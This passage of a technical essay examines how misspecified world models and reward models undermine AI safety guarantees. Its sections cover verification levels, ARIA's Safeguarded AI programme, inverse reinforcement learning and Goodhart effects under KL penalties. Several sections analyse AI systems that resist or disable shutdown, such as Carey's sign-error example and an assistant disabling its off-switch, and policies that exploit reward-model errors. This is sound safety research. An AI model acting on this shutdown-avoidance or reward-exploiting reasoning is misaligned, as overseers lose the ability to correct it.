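| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audited models include a correct one | Through an omission that the experts share |
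| 4 | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical law | The laws hold in the operating range, and the description of the machine and its surroundings is right | Through a wrong description, such as a part with an unknown defect |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing | Only through the specification, which may leave out the harm |

A level 1 simulator can predict well and still mislead a verifier. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that a model can learn that poor visibility correlates with collisions without capturing how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. Suppose human drivers slow down in fog and so have few accidents in it. A simulator trained on their records might predict that fog is harmless to a car that doesn't slow down.

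At level 2, developers check that the learner gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. This check would catch a learner that had ruled out Newtonian mechanics, but not one that lacked a mechanism nobody has described. An expert audit at level 3 can also miss omissions, just as the experts who designed the warning system at Thule failed to account for the moon.

Level 5 avoids misspecification by using no world model, but this rules out proving most of what people want to know. A verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can prove that a program sorts any list correctly, but not that acting on the sorted list will harm nobody. Even the sorting proof assumes an ideal computer, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

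One system can use world models of different strictness, such as a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Most of the risk then comes from the looser model.

### Allowing for more than will happen

The proof about the braking car needed only a lower bound on the deceleration. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) gives the similar example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

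A model is a *sound over-approximation* if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If every real state has a counterpart in the model, and the model allows a matching move whenever the world can move to a new state, then every real course of events has a counterpart in the model. If the counterpart of every harmful real state is also harmful in the model, and the model cannot reach a harmful state, then the world cannot reach one either.

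Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, so they suggest representing human behaviour with *nondeterminism*, which means listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

The car whose brakes deliver 8 m/s² is now approaching a pedestrian who stands 2 m from its lane. The specification requires the car to have stopped by the time the pedestrian reaches the lane. In the model, the pedestrian may set off at any moment and at any speed up to $u$ m/s. The car therefore has at least $2/u$ seconds to brake, so the verifier can permit speeds up to $16/u$ m/s. Suppose real pedestrians on this road never exceed 2 m/s. Any speed up to 8 m/s is then safe.

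| Assumed top speed of pedestrians (m/s) | Highest permitted car speed (m/s) | If a pedestrian sets off at 2 m/s | Safe speeds forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | car still moving at 8 m/s | none |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | car still moving at 2.7 m/s | none |
| 2 | 8 | stops just in time | none |
| 3 | 5.3 | stops with 0.33 s to spare | a third |
| 4 | 4 | stops with 0.5 s to spare | half |
| 10 | 1.6 | stops with 0.8 s to spare | 80% |

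Overestimating pedestrians' speed is safer than underestimating it, but it slows the car. A model that allowed for sprinters would hold the car to about 6 km/h beside every pedestrian, and the owner would probably switch the system off. The margin also covers only the quantity that the engineers thought to vary. If the model assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 3 m/s, a cyclist who swerves in at 6 m/s reaches the lane while the car is still moving at 2.7 m/s.

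The same trade-off appears in a dispute about machines that synthesise DNA. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, thinks we should not expect such machines to be provably safe. Ammann takes his argument to be that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. She replies that a narrower check would do. A computer would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair can let the virus in through a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect a human. She accepts that this test would also forbid some helpful gene therapies.

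Her test needs much less computation than simulating a body, but it is sound only if the protein model never misses an interaction and there is no other route into the cell. It also covers only infection, while the framework's own example of DNA screening includes toxic substances, which can kill without infecting anyone. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, suggests in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board should draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Safety would depend on the board's biological judgment instead of the model's accuracy, and every useful new sequence would have to wait for approval.

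Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". That is too sweeping for machines such as cars, for which control engineers already use bounds of this kind. His stronger complaint is that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but invoke the dangers of AI in general when they argue that the work is important. Ammann herself considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and best suited to domains with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. She argues that it matters because many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, would leave less for a hostile person or AI to attack.

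### Physics as the world model

Tegmark and Omohundro would start from the laws of physics, which corresponds to level 4. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that its best theories are completely accurate in some domains. The missing theory of quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to present-day AI systems. A specification can therefore require that the system never leave the domain where the theories are known to hold.

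This makes one part of realizability very plausible. But predicting what will happen requires initial conditions as well as the laws, and Dickson argues that the data about those conditions would have to be detailed and complete. He also points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021 with verified software. The guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer.

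Ammann replies that an exact forecast needs complete initial conditions but a bound does not. This is true, but where small errors keep multiplying, as in the unstable systems described earlier, the bound soon becomes too wide for the guarantee to be useful, even if the model's fundamental laws are exactly right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that building and verifying such models would also take an immense amount of computing. They suggest assembling the models from modules, much as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

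Engineers can also design the machine to fit the model. Omohundro gives the example of chip designers, who follow rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. For security, he says, the model must include the attacker. If attackers can reach a system only through its digital channels, proofs about the software are enough, but if they have physical access, the proofs need a model of the device itself. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a machine matches the one the proof describes and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would make it harder to swap in a different machine, but they add assumptions about how the hardware was made.

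Some useful models have no proved link to physics. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. Three extra springs in the simulation were a good enough substitute. As Ammann notes, this abstraction has no certified error bound, but a runtime monitor could compare it with real data and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged.

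The framework includes such monitors, and Dalrymple and colleagues stress that switching a system off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup controller that can bring it to a stop. The backup should have a smaller specification and rely on weaker assumptions about the road. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the system will remain, for the next two steps, in a state from which the backup can recover. The verifier then does not have to prove the main controller safe in the long run. This shortens the period over which model errors can accumulate, but the set of recoverable states also comes from a model.

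Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The two are compatible, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. His remark does show how easily the word "guaranteed" suggests an unconditional guarantee.

### What explicit assumptions are worth

An early reader of the framework asked what happens if the real world deviates from the model, and wanted guarantees like those in learning theory, which can hold for any distribution as long as training and test data share it. The reply was that this condition is in a sense a very simple world model, and that useful safety specifications need a more detailed one. The model would not have to be entirely accurate, as guarantees in cryptography and for aircraft controllers show, and the system could watch for deviations and switch to a safe mode.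 This is a sensible plan for making deviations rarer and reacting to them, but it leaves open how much safety remains during an undetected deviation.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this by including uncertainty about the world model in the model itself. The simplest version is the $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ bound discussed earlier, which requires a trustworthy $\varepsilon$. They also argue more generally that every safety strategy needs assumptions of this kind, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

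Explicit assumptions are useful because a regulator can dispute them, an engineer can measure them and a monitor can watch for violations. If pedestrians turn out to run at 4 m/s, the engineers know which number to change before rerunning the proof. Such assumptions tend to be left implicit in tests. A million miles without an accident suggests a low accident rate only if the roads stay the same, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

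But a test takes place in the world, so it can reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, such as the moon at Thule.

Stating an assumption also does not show how much depends on it. The engineers of the car with weak brakes could write down "at least 8 m/s²" without working out how far braking could fall below that figure before the car crashed, or how fast it would then hit. The framework's definition of a guaranteed safe system does not require this analysis. Adding it would make the defence much stronger, because an auditor could then see which assumptions deserve the most scrutiny.

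Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model with sufficient accuracy. But an attacker only needs a model that is accurate for one successful plan, while a verifier needs one that is accurate, or errs on the safe side, for every plan it might approve. And even if an AI can predict the world, people may not be able to read and audit its model.

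### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues for a limit that even a perfect world model would not remove. He treats an AI as a program and safety as a property of what the program computes. A fixed rule turns each program into its successor. His theorem assumes that

- what the successor computes depends only on what the current program computes, not on how its code is written;
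- the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one;
- a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof uses a safe program $q$ that the rule makes unsafe, and any computation $C$. A new program first runs $C$ and, if $C$ finishes, behaves like $q$. If $C$ finishes, the new program is safe and its successor is not. If $C$ runs forever, the new program never produces any output, so both it and its successor are unsafe. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would determine whether $C$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all computations.

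Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program known to be safe will also be safe. Lasting safety certificates would then be possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he calls narrow systems.

This conclusion does not follow for every rule that meets his conditions. In the proof, the program that runs forever is already unsafe, so a verifier given only safe programs can rule that case out. The conclusion fails in his own example, where a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and its successor responds at most to the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so a verifier that always answers "unsafe" is always right.

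The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor copies the original program but stops responding once it reaches an input for which the original outputs a 7. The successor of a safe program is then safe only if the original never outputs a 7, and no algorithm can decide whether this holds for all safe programs.

Even so, the result allows most of the certificates that engineers want. It rules out a verifier that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that approves only the changes it can prove safe. Such a verifier will reject some safe changes, much as the cautious model of pedestrians forbids some safe speeds. Gumbau Mezquita also says that the theorem need not apply if designers restrict self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes.

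For bounded domains, he accepts that a computer can in principle check any single finite system by exhaustive search, although in the worst case this would take impossibly long. No algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems of every size, but verifying a controller for a particular power grid, with fixed hardware and a limited set of updates, does not require one. The proof may also be short, as with the braking car, where one inequality covers every speed and distance.

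He further proves that a system can always fool a verifier that only observes its behaviour on finitely many inputs. This shows a limit of testing, but a verifier that reads the code can prove statements about all inputs at once. These theorems describe how hard it is to prove things about a program we know exactly. They do not address misspecification, and a certificate that overcomes this difficulty can still rest on a false model of the world.

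### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme to put these ideas into practice. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set the goal of convincingly demonstrating, in at least one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials, that an AI with quantitative safety guarantees can improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

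The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled the work on specialised machine learning, for which ARIA had set aside £18 million, because general models had improved faster than he expected and many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA (April 2026) described the handover from Dalrymple to Ammann and a shift towards cybersecurity.

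ARIA also dropped a planned second phase of physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on open-source tools for modelling and proof and is due to end in 2027.

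The change postpones the test of whether world models of physical systems work, though none of the stated reasons is that they failed. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* tender notice, the first phase funded requirements, datasets and evaluation methods, and only the second would have applied the programme's tools. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes another project, on AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The lack of safety guarantees has kept companies from adopting such agents. ARIA's programme pages do not report that anyone has tested a guarantee from the physical projects in a working supply chain or grid.

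ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing mathematical languages for world models, aiming to soundly over-approximate a wide range of domains. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

The strongest field test that Ammann cites comes from HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that assumptions about software and attackers can hold outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about models of weather, pilots or pedestrians, because the proofs covered only the software.

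ARIA is now trying to repeat that success on a larger scale. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions about the attacker. A separate team will then try to break into each system. If that team succeeds even though the proof is correct, either the specification left something out or one of the assumptions was false. As of early December 2026, ARIA had not announced which teams it would fund from its first cybersecurity call.

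## Reward models built on a wrong account of human choice

Someone can write down the specification for a power grid or a piece of security software, but for many other tasks nobody can say exactly what counts as a good result. In *reward learning*, engineers have a program infer this from people's choices. The program produces a reward function, which scores every outcome, and a second program then looks for actions with high scores. The inference needs one model class containing the reward functions people might have and another describing how people with a given reward function choose. An error in either class affects the scores, and the search for high scores can magnify it.

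### From choices to scores

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from a person's actions. A common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that in state $s$ they take action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward they can expect if they take $a$ and then act as well as possible. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and with a very large $\beta$ they almost always pick the best action.

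Developers of chatbots more often ask people to compare two answers. They then fit a score $r$ to each answer with the *Bradley–Terry* formula,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If 73% of people prefer A, its score is 1 point higher than B's.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, but a confident tone adds 2 to raters' impression of an answer. When they compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one, their impressions are 2 and 1, so they choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. A learner whose model of the raters omits this bias will score the wrong answer 1 point above the correct one. More comparisons will make that estimate more precise but won't correct it.

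The learner cannot detect the bias from the comparisons, because raters who value a confident tone and raters who are misled by it make the same choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns from a separate dataset how behaviour relates to reward. Its guarantee holds only if later demonstrators make the same kinds of mistakes as those in the dataset, which is again a realizability assumption.

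The Bradley–Terry formula also fails when no set of scores can describe people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this happens. First, preferences can be circular. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the formula predicts an even split for every pair. Second, raters can differ from one another. An even split between A and B may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equally large groups have strong opposite preferences, and pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the groups.

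### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the human model a learner can tolerate. Suppose people with reward $R$ behave according to a rule $g(R)$, while the learner assumes a different rule $f(R)$. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if $R_h$ always ranks policies in the same order as $R^*$. If the learner assumes the Boltzmann model, the error is harmless exactly when people behave like Boltzmann-rational agents with a reward that ranks policies in the same order as their own.

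A wrong $\beta$ passes this test because someone with $\beta = 2$ and reward $R$ makes the same choices as someone with $\beta = 1$ and reward $2R$, and doubling a reward does not change which policy is better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to people whose behaviour a nearby reward would explain. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so degradation is graceful, provided that a nearby reward exists.

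Many plausible errors are not of this kind. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor, no bound below 0.5 holds on the distance between the true and learned rewards, however small the error.

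An example shows why. Suppose a reward gives 980 points for entering a certain room, and takes away 20 for every further step there and 1,000 for leaving. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.98, these amounts always cancel. If the agent enters and stays for ever, for instance, the discounted future steps count as 49, and 980 − 20 × 49 = 0. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.98 therefore can't tell from behaviour whether a person's reward includes these amounts. But if the person's real factor is 0.99, the future steps count as 99, and the same amounts add up to a loss of 1,000 for anyone who enters and stays. When the two factors are closer together, larger amounts have the same effect.

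A slightly wrong model of the environment causes a similar problem. Suppose the learner believes that an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. It cannot tell whether the reward function adds 1,000 points to one outcome and subtracts 1,000 from the other. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, those adjustments change the action's average reward by 20 points.

Small errors in modelling a person's behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, someone who values the left of two doors 0.01 more than the right will choose it 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference will choose it 49.75% of the time. If the human model is off by half a percentage point, the inferred preference can therefore be the opposite of the real one. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model,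 has this weakness. It does little harm when the person is nearly indifferent, but people also choose almost at random when a decision is hard, and a hard decision may matter a great deal.

Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid some of these results by restricting the class of reward functions, for example by excluding those that assign strange values to entering rooms. The smaller class must still contain the true reward, which they note is not straightforward to ensure.

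### When better human models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward with a list of parameters, $\theta$, and assume that the data would identify $\theta$ uniquely if the human model were right.

In the worst case Hong and colleagues consider, a nearly correct model of the human can still lead to a large error. For any finite set of observed actions from a continuous range, one can construct a human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every state and for every reward, but who leads the learner to a squared error more than half the largest possible. This human is abnormally likely to take actions within extremely narrow intervals around the observed ones. Like the brittleness example of Owhadi and colleagues, the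 construction has to be tailored to the data, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

They exclude such cases by assuming that the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less popular, raising it further cannot make the action popular again. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

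$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real choices in } s\,\|\,\text{modelled choices in } s)\big],$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve as $\theta$ changes. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.005 nats, the squared error is at most 0.01, so the parameters are typically off by at most about 0.1. To reduce that tenfold, the divergence would have to fall a hundredfold.

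For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This goes to zero as the two factors approach each other, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of 500 nats. Near 0.99, the factors would have to agree to within one ten-millionth to bring the bound down to 0.01.

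Their experiments gave much better results than the bound guarantees. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position from their flights. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of human models that ranged from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. As the model became more realistic, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the result.

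These findings are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner estimated a single number, so the inferred reward could not contain hidden terms that cancel out. A neural network that can represent almost any reward can contain such terms. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards, since two tiny rewards can be very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. A designer therefore has to compromise, because a larger reward class is more likely to include everything people want but makes the inference less stable, since more rewards can explain the same behaviour.

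### An off-switch that depends on the reward class

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty about the reward would make a machine accept correction without any special rule. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell published in 2017, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let its owner decide. Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth +10 to its owner with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, waiting is worth 6 on average. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$ on average and is still the best option as long as $e$ is below 40%.

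The robot waits because it expects the owner's decision to tell it something about the reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a wrong reward class can remove this incentive. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a human and a machine pursue the same reward, but only the human knows what it is.)

In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2-52\theta$. $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which, and the system assigns equal probability to both. In one system out of ten, a programmer's sign error changes the formula to $2+52\theta$. The faulty system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the 1 for the safe action and the 0 for shutting down, so no information about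 $\theta$ would change its decision. It still has the right probabilities for $\theta$ and treats the human's orders as good evidence about $\theta$, but it does not shut down when ordered to.

In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50 in each. Even if everything goes perfectly in the other 95%, the human loses about 1.05 on average. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey every shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average.

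Hard-coding fails if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which the button does not work. The system will take that route because it predicts that it might otherwise have to shut down. Carey considers giving the system exactly the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the system slightly worse off than passing it. If avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, for instance because the system can use the button's parts for something else, the system will again avoid it.

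Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had already studied wrong reward classes in a related setting. Their robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose its three possible actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human orders the middle one. No weights make that action better than both others, so the robot will never carry out the order. In general, a robot that lacks some of the features people care about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a richer reward class than they seem to need.

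They also suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that acts on the reward that best fits its orders so far should nearly always follow the first order. If it would disobey that one, its model class is probably too small and it should defer. In *policy mixing*, another of their proposals, the robot follows orders for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted them well.

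Carey replies that policy mixing works only if the rest of the model is sound. Suppose a system's world model treats two different actions as one, and the human always orders the better one. The system will predict every order correctly, and after the trial period it may carry out the worse action forever. If the better action was to shut down, the system will never do so. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He also wants the system to have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible.

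*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate value that always takes priority over the task, so obedience does not depend on the agent having the right uncertainty about the reward. A sign error in the task reward would then do less damage, though an error in the definition of deference could still be serious.

Even a correct reward class does not guarantee deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. Suppose an assistant knows that a file is a duplicate and its user does not. The user would stop the assistant from deleting the file, so the assistant serves the user better, by the user's own standards, if it disables the off-switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out. An agent that can learn elsewhere what the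 human's decision would tell it may prefer to disable the switch, get that information and then decide.

### When no reward explains a correction

A robot can also check whether any reward in its class explains a person's behavior. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by treating $\beta$ as unknown. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's reward class does not include distance from the table. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot would have to treat the push as evidence for a reward it does know, such as a preference about some other object.

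Their robot instead updates its beliefs about $\theta$ and $\beta$ together. Suppose the person can either push or do nothing, and pushing costs 1 more than doing nothing under every reward in the class. The probability of a push is 0.7% with $\beta = 5$ and 50% with $\beta = 0$. If the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely, a single push raises the probability of $\beta = 0$ to 98.7%. A low $\beta$ for every $\theta$ means no reward in the class explains the person's behaviour. It also makes the robot draw weaker conclusions about $\theta$, because at $\beta = 0$ every reward predicts the push equally well.

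This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted. It would also infer a low $\beta$ if the person were careless, although a careless push and an unexplained preference call for different responses. Bobu and colleagues point out the more basic problem that a person may want something outside the class while each separate correction fits some reward inside it fairly well, in which case the robot will mistake misspecification for noise. This becomes more likely as the class grows, so the richer classes that Milli and colleagues recommend make the error harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues tested their method only on arm movements with a few reward parameters.

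### Selecting for value plus error

The damage from a wrong inferred reward depends on how hard a system optimises it, as well as on how far it is from the true reward. The same is true of a planner and its world model. Suppose an answer's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is its true value and $X$ is the error, and a system keeps only answers with high scores.

If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average true value of answers with score $u$ is

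$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

If true values and errors have equal standard deviations, a high score is on average half error and half true value. The best-scoring of 10 answers has an average true value 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.3 for the best of 1,000 and 3.4 for the best of a million.

Now suppose the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, let errors larger than $x$ in size occur with probability $1/(1+x)^3$ and be positive or negative equally often. Their standard deviation is still 1. The table shows the average true value of the answers that pass a minimum score.

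| Minimum score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

When the minimum score is 2, the heavy-tailed error does slightly less harm than the normal error because most of its values are small. As the minimum rises, the true value of the answers that pass keeps rising if the error is normal, but falls back towards the average if it is heavy-tailed. With a heavy-tailed error, an answer is much more likely to score 10 because of a single error of about 10 than because it is extraordinarily good, so almost all the answers that pass are ordinary ones with huge errors.

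This is a form of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies. The table shows the weak version, since the true value never falls below the average.

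The assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it and reports that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. This cannot hold for every kind of dependence if the effect is judged by the average true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case in which the true value $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1, and the score is exact except for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with standard deviation 2. All the tails are light and the error is zero on average for every $V$. But the highest scores come almost entirely from answers in that range with large errors, so the average true value stays below 1 however high the minimum score.

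### What a KL penalty can prevent

Chatbot developers usually limit optimisation with a penalty. They train the chatbot, called the *policy*, to maximise its reward-model score minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the base model, the version before this training. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers similar to those the reward model scores accurately.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's answers contains an invented quotation, and the reward model overrates these answers by 10 points. The average error over all the base model's answers is only 0.001, so a test on typical answers would hardly reveal it. A policy that always invents a quotation gains 10 points, and its KL divergence from the base model is $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats. If such answers were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the divergence would rise only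 to 16.1 nats. A low training error therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimised policy has low regret. The KL penalty helps, but it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the overrated answers are.

A KL penalty may give no protection when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the base model's answers are heavy-tailed, then for any $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence from the base model below $\varepsilon$. If the true value is light-tailed, the true value of these policies approaches a level no higher than the base model's as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

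The proof works by moving a little probability far into the tail. If scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, a policy can raise its average by at least 10 by scoring 1,000 or more on 1% of its answers. The base model scores that high about once in two billion answers, and the policy's KL divergence from it is 0.16 nats. Scoring a million or more once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normally distributed, scoring 1,000 or more on 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

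Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's true value rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided that the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit.

The catastrophic theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve the true value. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, but the bound can itself be a misspecification. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

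They also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the models overrated and found an example that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The base model was so unlikely to write that text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

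### Measurements of over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of reward model overoptimisation in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised policies against the proxies. A policy's gold score first rose roughly with the square root of its KL divergence from the base model, then levelled off or fell even as training continued to raise the proxy score.

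Light-tailed, independent errors would not produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value, for example because answers the proxy overrates tend to have features people dislike. They also say the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

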